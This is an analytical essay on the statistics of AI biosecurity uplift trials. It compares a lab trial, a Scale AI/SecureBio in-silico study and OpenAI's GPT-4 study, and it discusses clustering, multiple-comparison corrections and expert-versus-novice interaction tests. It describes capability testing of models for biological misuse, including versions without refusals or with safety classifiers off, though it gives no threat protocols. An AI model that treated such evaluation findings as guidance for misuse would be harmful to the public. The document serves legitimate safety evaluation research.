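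Researchers can also keep an early failure from preventing people from attempting later steps. On the second day of the Active Site trial, so few people were passing the pipetting task that the researchers let them move on with a lower score. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends going further and dividing the work into independent segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next with working materials. If 40% of people succeed at each of three unrelated segments, only 6.4% will succeed at all three, but each segment gives nearly as much information as a task can. A trial divided this way measures how well people do the parts and can miss the difficulty of putting them together.

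The same paper argues for tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can finish, because uplift will not show if most people succeed without AI. It suggests making tasks harder with short deadlines or mislabelled samples. This works if AI makes a very large difference. If nobody succeeds with the web and 20% succeed with AI, a one-sided Fisher's exact test needs about 33 people per arm for 80% power. If only 3% succeed with AI, it needs about 220 per arm. A low success rate in the control arm is not a problem by itself, but the design relies on a much higher rate in the AI arm, and the rate in Active Site's AI arm was not much higher.

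Using both an easier and a harder version of the task is safer when nobody knows how much AI will help. The easier version might supply the right materials, while the harder one leaves participants to find them. If the harder version turns out to be impossible or the easier one trivial, the other version can still show an effect. But each version gets only part of the sample, and participants assigned to a version that nobody can do provide almost no information.

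None of these changes can show whether the task was possible in the time allowed. Researchers could test that by adding a small third arm in which novices have an expert coach. Drug trials sometimes give one arm a medicine already known to work, for the same reason. If 60% of the coached novices succeeded and about 6% of those in each of the other two arms did, good advice would have been enough, and the models had not provided it. If the coached novices also succeeded only 6% of the time, the deadline or the equipment was the obstacle, and even excellent advice from a chatbot could not have produced much uplift.

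The Los Alamos pilot came closest to this, but its expert helped people in both arms when they got stuck. This raised success in both arms by an unknown amount, so the researchers caution against treating the control arm's results as typical. Giving the expert's help only in a separate arm would make its effect measurable.

About 20 people would be enough for a coached arm, because the difference it is meant to detect is so large. At Active Site's average cost per participant, that would add roughly $250,000, plus the coaches' pay. The coaches would need firm limits on their hours and would have to advise without doing the work themselves. A coached arm would not increase the power of the comparison between AI and the web, but it would have shown whether Active Site's novices failed because they needed better advice or because they needed more time.

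## Can many answers from each person make up for having few people?

A laboratory trial gets only a few results from each participant, because growing cells takes weeks. One person at a computer can answer dozens of questions in that time, so a small group can produce hundreds of results. The AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio took this approach in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* and found a large uplift, but ten people gave most of the answers.

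### Ten people and about 394 answers

The researchers gave novices tasks from eight benchmarks. Six consist of fairly short questions, for instance about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. The ten people who answered them had mostly studied subjects such as English, film and psychology. Over two months, they alternated between answering one question with several AI models and the web and the next with the web alone. Most of the 206 questions were given to two people, which makes about 394 answers, or 39 per person.

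Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, did the long tasks from the other two benchmarks. Each usually did one task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. The time limit was 90 minutes for most of the short questions and 13 hours for the longest task.

| Task | Web only | Web and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
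| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Coding task on gene fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Novices with AI also beat biology experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the experts scored 22.2%. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. Scale Labs writes in its own account of the study that years of biology study can sometimes "be approximated in hours with an LLM". That conclusion is too strong, because the experts had less time.

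The coding result comes from about 15 people. Its percentages are consistent with 7 of 9 people succeeding with AI and 1 of 6 without it, which would give a two-sided p value of 0.04. Even a 61-point difference is only just significant in a group this small.

Long-Form Virology was the only benchmark without uplift. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper behind the task, and they suggest that this left AI with less to add. That is plausible, but this task also had only about 15 participants, and a trial with seven or eight people per arm has 80% power only to detect effects of about 1.5 standard deviations or more. Participants with AI did significantly better on one part of the task and worse on three others. Scale Labs also writes that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks, but this task was the longest and showed no uplift.

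Across all the tasks, the odds ratio was 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The adjusted accuracies were about 5% and just over 17%, which differ by a factor of roughly 3.4, so the odds ratio does not mean "4.16 times more accurate".

### Why forty answers are not worth forty people

Forty answers from one person usually contain less information than one answer from each of forty people, because someone who is good at searching the web, for example, will tend to do well on all forty questions. Statisticians call this clustering and measure it with the intraclass correlation, the correlation between two answers from the same person. It is 0 when a person's result on one question doesn't help to predict their result on another, and 1 when each person gets either everything right or everything wrong.

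The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. If each person gives m answers, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. Suppose ten people were split into two arms of five, and each answered 40 questions.

| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | What the 200 answers in each arm are worth |
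|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 independent answers |
| 0.05 | 2.95 | 68 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 41 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 16 |
| 1 | 40 | 5 |

Asking each person more questions soon stops helping. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, that person can never provide more information than ten independent answers would, however many questions they answer. An analysis that ignored this correlation would use a standard error less than half the correct size. Even if AI made no difference, that analysis would produce a statistically significant result about 38% of the time.

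People differ consistently in their skill at biology tasks. Hong and colleagues fitted statistical models to the results of their laboratory trial, both with and without accounting for each person's skill. Accounting for skill improved the score for predicting held-out results from −362.7 to −309.0, where closer to zero is better.

Clustering can also affect simple percentages. The Scale AI study reports that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. That percentage appears to be out of 77, although the study had only 57 participants. Every figure in the same column fits a total of 77, and two of them, 2.6% and 3.9%, are too close together to come from 57 or fewer people. They differ by 1.3 points, but one person in a group that size makes up at least 1.7%. The researchers probably counted each person once per benchmark, so the ten people who answered the short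 questions may each appear up to six times.

### Comparing people with themselves

The study used a within-person design. Each of the ten people worked both with and without AI, so the researchers could compare the same person's accuracy in the two conditions. Someone who is good at searching has that advantage in both, and subtracting one accuracy from the other removes it.

Having each person alternate between conditions can make the estimate much more precise. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, ten people who alternate give as much information as about 220 independent answers per condition, compared with 41 if they were split into two arms. This assumes that AI helps everyone equally.

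If some people gain much more from AI than others, subtraction does not remove that difference. Suppose AI raises accuracy from 12% to 36% on average, a gain of 24 points, and individual gains have a standard deviation of 15 points. The table shows the standard error of the average gain.

| People | Answers from each | If everyone gains equally | If gains vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 4.1 points | 6.3 points |
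| 40 | 10 | 4.1 points | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 4 | 4.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 400 | 1.3 points | 4.9 points |

When gains vary from person to person, 40 people answering ten questions each give a slightly better estimate than ten people answering 400 each, with a tenth as many answers in total. Ten people are too few to average out differences in how well people use AI, however many questions each one answers.

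Even with so few people, the 95% interval in this example would be well above zero. For ten people with 40 answers each, it would run from about 10 to 38 points after a correction for the small number of people, compared with 16 to 32 if everyone gained equally. The Scale AI study is therefore good evidence that AI helped these people answer these questions, but much weaker evidence about how much it would help novices in general.

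The ten were also an unusual group. Most of those who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, and some of the study's participants had experience testing language models. In notes on a web-only question, one participant mentioned "past wet lab work". In a group of ten, one person with laboratory experience provides about a tenth of the data.

Researchers can recruit more people when the task needs only a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes a study that invited more than 7,000 people, registered over 2,000 and ended with 527 usable red teams of non-experts across three conditions and four subject areas.

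### How the analysis should treat people and questions

Researchers usually handle repeated answers with a mixed model, which separates several influences on each answer:

answer = average effect of AI + person's ability + question's difficulty + person's own response to AI + chance

For right-or-wrong answers, the model adds these terms on the log-odds scale. It treats the people as a sample from a larger population, and can treat the questions the same way. The question term matters because an easy question raises the score of everyone who is asked it. The term for a person's own response to AI accounts for the difference between the last two columns of the table above. Leaving it out means assuming that AI helps everyone equally, and usually makes the interval too narrow.

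The Scale AI paper does not describe the statistical model behind the 4.16 figure. Its appendix describes models for a different analysis, of participants' written comments about their work. These include terms for people and questions, and a term for each person's response to AI, which the researchers dropped if the calculation failed. The main result may come from a similar model, but the paper mentions only "adjusting for variability".

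The published interval is roughly as wide as about 450 independent answers would produce if raw accuracy was around 12% without AI and 36% with it, and the whole study collected about that many answers. This suggests that the statistical model included little allowance for differences in how much AI helped each person, but the interval may also be this narrow because these ten people happened to have similar gains.

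The researchers could publish each of the ten people's accuracy with and without AI, which would allow a simple check that doesn't depend on the choice of statistical model. If AI made no difference, and each person were as likely to score higher with AI as without it, the chance of all ten scoring higher with AI would be 1 in 1,024. Readers could also see whether one or two people accounted for most of the gain.

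### What alternation leaves open

The ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, so they always knew whether they would have AI for the next question. Anyone with some choice of question could have saved one that looked hard for a turn with AI. The researchers do not report that anybody did this.

The rule for choosing tasks could also have interfered with the alternation. Participants worked on whichever benchmark had the fewest completed tasks. If two benchmarks had equal totals, a person working alone would switch between them while also switching AI on and off, and could end up doing one benchmark only with AI and the other only without. Ten people adding to the same totals would mostly break up this pattern. Randomising the order within each pair of questions would have prevented both problems with almost no extra effort and kept the conditions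 just as balanced.

Carry-over is harder to prevent. Someone who learns a concept from a chatbot on Monday still knows it on Tuesday, when they have only the web. This raises their score without AI and shrinks the measured uplift. But people who are used to AI may put less effort into the questions they must answer without it, which inflates the measured uplift. The researchers may have encouraged this by asking participants, after each web-only task, which obstacles they suspected an LLM would have helped them overcome. The researchers could look for carry-over by checking whether the gap between the conditions changed over the two months.

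Cheating probably does not explain the large effect. A few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench posted in full online, but people could search the web in both conditions, and the largest gaps reported for the short questions were on tests whose answers were not public. Participants who secretly used a chatbot on web-only questions would have made the uplift look smaller.

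### Why did the laboratory trial find so little?

Kelly and colleagues recommend replacing the label "human uplift study" with a description that names the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison. The Scale AI study and the Active Site trial match quite well on three of these. Both gave novices leading models from mid-2025 and compared them with novices who had only the web, but they measured very different outcomes.

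| | Scale AI study | Active Site trial |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Correct answers, designs and code | Three completed laboratory tasks |
| Participants | 57, ten of whom gave most of the answers | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours per task | Eight weeks |
| Success with the web only | About 5% (adjusted) | 6.6% |
| Success with the web and AI | Just over 17% (adjusted) | 5.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | 0.78 (0.2 to 3.0) |

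Differences between the models cannot explain the gap, because the two lists of models largely overlap. Safeguards cannot explain it either, because the laboratory trial found less uplift even with the safety classifiers switched off.

AI probably did help less in the laboratory, because low success rates and a shortage of results explain only part of the difference between the two studies' results. The base rates were similar, and the Scale AI study had far more answers with which to detect a difference. But if AI had multiplied the odds of finishing the laboratory tasks by 4.16, about 23% of the AI arm would have finished, and the trial would have had a little over an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Comparing the two odds ratios directly gives a p value of about 0.02, or 0.03 if the Scale AI interval should be 50% wider. The cell culture results also suggest a smaller effect in the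 laboratory. More than half of each arm succeeded at cell culture, so there was no floor effect, and the odds ratio was 1.8, with an interval from 0.9 to 3.5.

Hands-on skill seems to explain only part of the difference between the two studies. *From Protocol to Pipette* compares them and concludes that the cognitive barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. A chatbot cannot do the physical work, and participants in both arms of the laboratory trial found YouTube more helpful than any single model. But some of the difficulty in that trial arose at the computer. Participants with AI submitted their first request for DNA-assembly materials sooner than those without, but Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. Long-Form Virology involved no laboratory work and also showed no uplift.

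The two studies also differ in how much work remains after the model has answered. In the Scale AI study, a model's answer could be the finished product, and 80.5% of the entries for people with AI record a request for a direct answer. Specialists had already written the questions in technical language. In the laboratory, novices had to notice that something was wrong, describe it and then act on the reply. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. The Scale AI results are consistent with the second concern, because people who said they were 100% confident in an answer they had reached with AI were right only about 45% of the time. Such errors can be more serious in a laboratory, where acting on a wrong answer can waste days of work rather than lose one mark on a test.

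AI may also add less when the web already offers a good guide. With the web alone, novices scored 5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, but 55% of them succeeded at cell culture. Long-Form Virology fits this pattern, since everyone had the key paper and the control group scored 58%. DNA assembly is an exception, because only 18% of the control group succeeded and AI still did not help.

Differences in skill with AI could matter too. Some of the Scale AI participants had tested language models before, while the laboratory participants had a four-hour course. Heavier AI use did not predict success at cell culture, but amount of use is a poor measure of skill.

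The two studies cannot separate these last explanations because the laboratory trial combined hands-on work, unprompted questions, longer tasks and less experienced users. *From Protocol to Pipette* proposes studying novices who use AI to design an experiment that trained staff or laboratory robots then carry out. With a web-only control arm, such a trial could show whether AI improves the plans when the novices' manual skill is not a limit. Another group of novices could carry out a plan written by an expert. If they also failed, better advice alone would not have been enough.

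Researchers would need to give each of several technicians plans from both arms, without telling them which plans came from people with AI. If one technician carried out all the AI arm's plans and another all the control arm's, the researchers would have hundreds of results but could not separate the effect of AI from the difference between the two technicians.

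## How should a trial treat many outcomes tested at once?

The Scale AI study used eight benchmarks and the Active Site trial had five tasks. Each extra outcome raises the probability that at least one result will be significant by chance. If AI has no effect on any outcome, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%. With 50, it is 92%, and on average two or three of the tests will be significant.

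Outcomes from the same people are rarely independent, which reduces the risk of false positives but doesn't remove it. If every pair of results had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive in 50 one-sided tests would still be about 47%.

The number of tests matters only if researchers or readers can choose among the results. The European medicines regulator's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (EMEA, 2002) identifies the danger as any opportunity to pick the most favourable of several analyses. A team that names one primary outcome beforehand, and judges the trial by it, can measure 49 other outcomes without making a false positive on the primary one more likely.

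### Three corrections on one list

Suppose a trial tests five outcomes and gets p values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.30. Without a correction, the first four are significant.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With five tests, each p value must be below 0.01, so only 0.004 passes. Each test then has a 1% chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one is no more than 5%, however the outcomes are related. The correction is stricter than necessary when outcomes are strongly related, and in the example of 50 correlated tests it would hold the chance of a false positive to about 3% instead of 5%. The correction is named after Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, although *Etymologia* (2015) traces it to Olive Jean Dunn.

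Holm's procedure tests the p values from smallest to largest and relaxes the limit after each success. The smallest, 0.004, is below 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01, so it passes. The next, 0.012, is below 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125 and also passes. The third, 0.020, is above 0.05 ÷ 3 = 0.0167, so it fails and the procedure stops. Holm's procedure gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer significant results. In *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US drug regulator, the FDA, calls Holm's procedure preferable in many cases.

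The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sets a limit for each p value by multiplying 0.05 by the p value's rank and dividing by the number of tests, which gives limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. It then finds the largest p value within its limit, here 0.020, and counts that result and all those with smaller p values as significant.

| p value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
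|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.01, significant | 0.01, significant | 0.01, significant |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125, significant | 0.02, significant |
| 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03, significant |
| 0.045 | 0.01 | not tested | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.01 | not tested | 0.05 |

Benjamini-Hochberg yields more significant results than Bonferroni or Holm because its guarantee is weaker. Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false positive, while Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, which *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board* defines as the expected proportion of false positives among the significant results. With that rate limited to 5%, a laboratory that found 20 significant results should expect about one of them to be false, which is reasonable when the purpose is to decide what to investigate next.

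### What a correction costs

A stricter limit makes real effects harder to detect. With 50 tests, the Bonferroni limit is 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001. For a two-sided test, 3.29 then replaces 1.96 in the formula for the minimum detectable effect:

(3.29 + 0.84) × √(2 ÷ 25) ≈ 1.2 standard deviations

With 25 people per arm and no correction, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. At the corrected significance threshold, that chance falls to about 27%, and the trial would need about 54 people per arm to bring it back to 80%.

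### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

These numbers match a study that OpenAI published in January 2024, when GPT-4 was its leading model. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the dispute over the statistics applies to any trial with many outcomes.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts, who had PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students, who had taken at least one university biology course. Researchers randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well, which made four sets of 25 people. The experts had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions and the students had the ordinary one, so the two groups' gains are not directly comparable.

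The 100 participants each did five written research tasks in random order, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. They worked in supervised sessions of up to five hours, and all but two finished in time. Participants in the control arm could be disqualified for using generative AI, including the AI built into search engines. A specialist graded the answers without knowing which came from people with GPT-4, and a second specialist checked the grades.

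OpenAI used five measures for each task: accuracy, completeness and innovation, each graded from 1 to 10, the time taken, and the participant's own rating of the difficulty. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Average completeness was 0.82 points higher among experts and 0.41 points higher among students, though OpenAI notes that models write at length and that people using only the web may not record everything they find. The other three measures showed no clear benefit. OpenAI reported none of the differences as statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

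According to the appendix, OpenAI reached that result by running a one-sided t-test, which compares two averages, on each of five measures for each of five tasks in each of two groups, for a total of 50 tests. After a Bonferroni correction, it found nothing significant. The appendix does not state the corrected significance threshold, but for 50 tests it would be 0.001. OpenAI then repeated the analysis with the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of averages, and again found nothing significant. Repeating the analysis does not add to the multiple-comparisons problem, because it checks whether the same conclusion holds under another method and does not give anyone a new result to choose.

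An average gain of 0.88 points was unlikely to pass such a limit. For instance, if experts' scores on a single task had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the difference on that task would have had to reach about 2.3 points to pass.

OpenAI adds in footnote C that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that outcome and made no correction. The footnote does not specify the group, but the difference is almost certainly the experts' gain of 0.88 points. With 25 people per arm, that gain is significant if people's average scores have a standard deviation of up to about 1.85 points. The other group's gain of 0.25 points is significant only if the standard deviation is about half a point or less, which is implausibly small on a ten-point scale.

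OpenAI also tested whether more people with GPT-4 reached an accuracy score that might matter in practice, which it set at 8 out of 10. It compared the groups on each task using Barnard's exact test, which is similar to Fisher's but usually less strict in small samples. More people with GPT-4 reached the threshold on almost every task, but no difference was significant. OpenAI also compared the average number of tasks on which participants in each group reached the threshold. The increase among experts was moderately large but not significant, and a threshold of 7 gave a similar result. At 9 or 10, too few people reached the threshold on most tasks for the comparison to be useful.

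### The objection from Gary Marcus

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, replied that OpenAI's correction had hidden a result that should worry people. In his view, the Bonferroni correction is meant for studies in which researchers try many comparisons with no hypothesis and report whichever one works. He argued that OpenAI didn't need it because the company had a single, obvious question from the start, whether a language model makes people more accurate.

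He is right about the principle, and the FDA takes the same position on a single primary outcome fixed in advance. But OpenAI's account names no primary outcome and lists accuracy as one of five measures. If someone picks the experts' total accuracy because it looks best among five totals in each of two groups, they are choosing from ten results, and the Bonferroni limit is 0.005. OpenAI does not report whether the result would meet that limit. Still, accuracy was the natural choice because OpenAI listed it first and based the threshold analysis on it, so the uncorrected result deserves more weight than the best of 50 unrelated tests would.

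Marcus also points out that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks in the threshold analysis. If GPT-4 made no difference, that would happen by chance only 1 time in 32, or 3%. This calculation would be valid if a different set of experts had done each task, but the same 50 people did all five. If the AI arm happened to get the abler experts, it would tend to lead on every task, even with a useless chatbot.

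| Correlation between one person's results on different tasks | Chance that the AI arm leads on all five tasks if AI makes no difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 50% |

So even a weak correlation takes the result past 5%. Marcus quotes a colleague whose reasoning has the same flaw. The colleague expected a combined test of all five measures to be "massively significant" because nine of ten comparisons pointed the same way. The combined test might well be significant, but the agreement between comparisons doesn't establish that, because all ten came from only two independent groups of people.

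Marcus's most striking figure is for the formulation task, where 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with 1 of 25 without it. He describes this as a fourfold difference in the chance of success. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of the five successful experts would be in the AI arm 17% of the time by chance (one-sided Fisher's exact test). The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from roughly 0.5 to more than 30. Marcus also picked this task after seeing the results, and corrections for multiple comparisons are meant to account for that kind of selection.

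His remaining points are sound. A non-significant result does not prove GPT-4 makes no difference, 25 people per arm is few, and a pass mark throws away information. He recommends a larger follow-up with experts and one pre-registered test, without a Bonferroni correction.

Footnote C supports his conclusion better than his own calculations do. If the experts' gain of 0.88 points was significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level, its standard error was at most about 0.52 points, and the two-sided 95% confidence interval is no wider than about −0.2 to +1.9. This is moderate evidence that a version of GPT-4 without refusals helped experts write more accurate answers, but it is not enough to conclude that GPT-4 helped them on any particular task.

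Matthew Walsh (2024) reviewed the dispute in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and wrote that without the correction "the results would have been statistically significant". His claim is broader than OpenAI's footnote, which covers only total accuracy.

Walsh also points out that someone who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones. OpenAI applied this rule within each section of a task, reasoning that an early failure would prevent success anyway. The rule makes the grade more realistic, but it can give nearly the same score to someone who knew almost everything and someone who knew nothing. This adds chance variation to the scores, which makes a real gain harder to detect whatever correction the researchers use. Walsh's objection that OpenAI tested a single threat scenario is less convincing, because OpenAI describes five tasks involving different processes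 and biological agents.

### One primary outcome or a composite score

Researchers can avoid most of these arguments by planning fewer tests. The simplest plan is to name one primary outcome, test it at the full 5% significance level, and treat everything else as supporting detail. But that outcome may turn out to be uninformative, as happened when so few of Active Site's novices completed the three core tasks.

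Hong and colleagues tested their four secondary outcomes, the success rates for individual tasks, without a correction because each outcome "reflects a distinct laboratory skill" and they considered a correction overly conservative. This reasoning holds only if readers treat each task as a separate question. If they look for uplift on any task, distinct skills make a correction more necessary, because the results are closer to independent and four independent tests give at least one false positive 19% of the time. A correction would have affected only the cell culture success rate among regular attenders, where the p value of 0.025 is above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0125 for four tests.

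A composite score, such as OpenAI's total accuracy, combines each person's results on several tasks into one number. Averaging reduces the variation specific to each task, so a small gain on every task becomes easier to detect. The table assumes five tasks, 25 people per arm, a correlation of 0.3 between one person's scores on different tasks, and two-sided tests.

| True effect of AI | Power of one test on the average score | Chance that at least one of five tests is significant after Bonferroni |
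|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations on every task | about 75% | about 55% |
| 1 standard deviation on one task, nothing on the others | about 18% | about 80% |

The second row matters in misuse research because, if one step of an attack stops most people, a model that helps only with that step could be dangerous, and an average would usually hide that effect. The FDA warns that a composite can mislead when its parts differ in importance, and recommends examining each part. Adding measures that nobody expects to change also makes a composite less sensitive. If OpenAI had averaged accuracy with innovation and self-rated difficulty, a real gain in accuracy would have been harder to find.

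Requiring a significant result on every task is a poor rule for detecting danger. It needs no correction for multiple testing, because researchers can't pick out one favourable result. But if each of five independent tests has 80% power, all five reach significance only 33% of the time, so a developer who followed this rule would miss real uplift in about two trials in three.

### An ordered sequence or a hierarchical model

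In an ordered sequence, researchers rank the outcomes before the trial and test them in that order, each at the full 5%, until one is not significant. If the five p values above were tested in the order 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.045, 0.30, four results would be significant. If the outcome with p = 0.30 had come first, none would be. The FDA gives an example in which the first outcome has p = 0.59 and the second has p = 0.001. The second counts as non-significant, although it would have been significant under a Bonferroni correction.

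A sequence therefore works well when researchers can tell which outcome is most likely to show an effect. In a study like OpenAI's, they might have tested the experts' total accuracy first, their total completeness second, and the individual tasks after that. In the Active Site trial, a sequence that began with the primary outcome would have stopped after that test.

A hierarchical model, like the one from the Active Site trial, pulls noisy estimates towards their average instead of raising the standard of evidence for each outcome. Suppose experts' gains on five tasks were 2.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0 points, each with a standard error of 0.7. Differences of that size between tasks would arise largely by chance. A simple model that treats the five estimates as independent, for ease of calculation, would move the gain of 2.0 to about 1.1 and the gain of 0 to about 0.7. The task with the largest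 gain would no longer stand out, but the estimates would still show a general gain.

Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, recommend such models because using the relations between outcomes makes all the estimates more accurate. They object both to leaving many related results unadjusted and to using Bonferroni routinely. The drawback, as in the Active Site analysis, is that researchers have to judge whether the tasks are similar enough for results on one to improve the estimates for another.

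A pre-registered average over the tasks would be the best primary outcome for a trial of OpenAI's size, because 25 people per arm are too few to support 50 separate conclusions. A hierarchical model could show whether the gains differ between tasks. If one step worries the researchers most, they should test it separately and split the 5% significance level, for instance into 2.5% for that step and 2.5% for the average.

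### Why too much correction errs towards reassurance

The usual corrections come from fields where a significant result favours the people running the trial. A drug company wants to show that its drug works, and if it can choose among 50 outcomes, it will probably find one that looks favourable. The FDA states that it controls false positives to reduce the chance of "a false favorable conclusion". In a misuse trial, a significant result is unfavourable, so a correction that makes significance harder to reach makes it easier to report that a model gives no significant uplift.

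Drug regulators treat tests for side effects differently from tests for benefits. In its guidance on statistical principles, the FDA accepts corrections for multiple tests of safety outcomes but says that missing a real harm is usually the greater concern. The EMEA calls correction "counterproductive for considerations of safety" when researchers run many tests to flag possible risks. An uplift trial is more like this search for side effects than a test of whether a drug works.

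Greenland and Hofman argue that every correction contains a judgement about how harmful each kind of error is. They consider Bonferroni justified only if, for everyone affected, real effects are very unlikely and false positives are so much more harmful than false negatives that power of only a few per cent for each test is acceptable. Few people concerned about biological attacks would accept that judgement. OpenAI wrote that false negatives may be much more harmful than false positives in this kind of evaluation, yet its headline result relied on a method designed to prevent false positives.

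Greenland and Hofman also advise readers to ask who gains from a correction. A developer gains from a strict one, and can make it stricter, even unintentionally, by measuring more outcomes. If OpenAI had tested only accuracy, on five tasks in two groups, the Bonferroni limit would have been 0.005. Adding four other measures lowered it to 0.001, although time taken and self-rated difficulty are irrelevant to whether GPT-4 made people more accurate.

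However, a developer that abandoned corrections and ran 50 tests on every model would get an alarm nearly every time, even from harmless models, and would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Researchers can prevent this by deciding in advance how they will respond to each result. A significant result on the primary outcome could lead to stronger safeguards, while an uncorrected significant result on one of many other outcomes could lead to a new trial of that task alone. Researchers can also publish every estimate with its confidence interval, so that readers can choose a correction based on how they weigh false alarms against missed risks.

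## Can a trial show whether experts gain more than novices?

Some trials recruit both specialists and beginners and report a separate result for each group. A statistically significant benefit in one group but not the other does not show that AI helped the first group more, though readers usually draw that conclusion.

Suppose AI raises experts' average score by 10 points out of 100 and novices' by 6, each with a standard error of 4. The experts' gain is significant (p = 0.01) and the novices' gain is not (p = 0.13). But the gains differ by 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −7 to +15, so the data are compatible with both groups gaining equally or with novices gaining more.

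Such split results are common even when AI helps both groups by the same amount. If the test in each group has 80% power, 32% of trials will produce a significant result in only one group. If each test has 50% power, half of trials will.

### Four times as many people, or sixteen

To find out whether experts gain more from AI than novices, researchers have to test the difference between the two groups' gains. Statisticians call this an interaction test because it tests whether the effect of AI depends on expertise.

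Testing whether experts gain more than novices takes far more people than testing AI's overall effect. A trial of N people, half experts and half novices, in which half of each group get AI, has four cells of N ÷ 4 people. If scores within each cell have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of each cell's average is 4σ² ÷ N. Each group's gain is the difference between two of these averages, so its variance is 8σ² ÷ N. The difference between the two gains uses all four averages, so its variance is 16σ² ÷ N. The overall effect is the mean of the two gains, and its variance is 4σ² ÷ N.

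| Quantity | Standard error | Smallest effect detectable with 100 people and 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Overall effect of AI | 2σ ÷ √N | 0.56 standard deviations |
| Effect in one group | √8 σ ÷ √N | 0.79 |
| Difference between the groups' effects | 4σ ÷ √N | 1.12 |

The standard error of the difference between experts' and novices' gains is twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times the sample, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times the sample.

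The invented trial needed 580 people to detect an overall effect of 10 percentage points. If experts gained 15 points and novices 5, it would need about 2,300 people to detect the 10-point difference between their gains. If experts gained 12.5 points and novices 7.5, it would need about 9,300 to detect the 5-point difference. With 580 people, its power to detect the difference would be 29% in the first case and 11% in the second.

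Experts are usually harder to recruit than novices, so the trial needs an even larger sample. If only one participant in five is an expert, the standard error of the difference between experts' and novices' gains is 2.5 times that of the overall effect, and detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes more than six times the sample. Adding novices soon stops helping, because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the experts' gain.

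Researchers also need to define expertise before they see the results. If they can set the threshold afterwards at two years of training, five years or a doctorate, one of those thresholds may produce a significant difference by chance.

### Why the scale can reverse the answer

Even a trial with unlimited participants may not settle which group gained more, because the answer can depend on how gain is measured. If AI raises novices' success rate from 5% to 10% and experts' from 50% to 60%, experts gain more percentage points, but novices have the larger relative increase.

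| Measure | Novices | Experts | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 5 points | 10 points | Experts |
| Risk ratio | 2.0 | 1.2 | Novices |
| Odds ratio | 2.1 | 1.5 | Novices |
| Reduction in the failure rate | 5% | 20% | Experts |
| Shift in skill, if skill follows a bell curve | 0.36 standard deviations | 0.25 standard deviations | Novices |

With about 2,000 people in each of the four cells, a trial would have 80% power to show that experts gained more percentage points than novices. It would also have about 99% power to show that novices had the larger risk ratio, and both findings would be correct.

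The risk ratio puts experts at a disadvantage because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. The largest possible risk ratio is therefore 1 divided by the base rate. That maximum is 20 for a group that starts at 5%, 2 for a group that starts at 50%, and 1.25 for one that starts at 80%. If AI enabled every expert in the example to succeed, their risk ratio would be 2, the same as the novices' ratio if their success rate rose from 5% to 10%.

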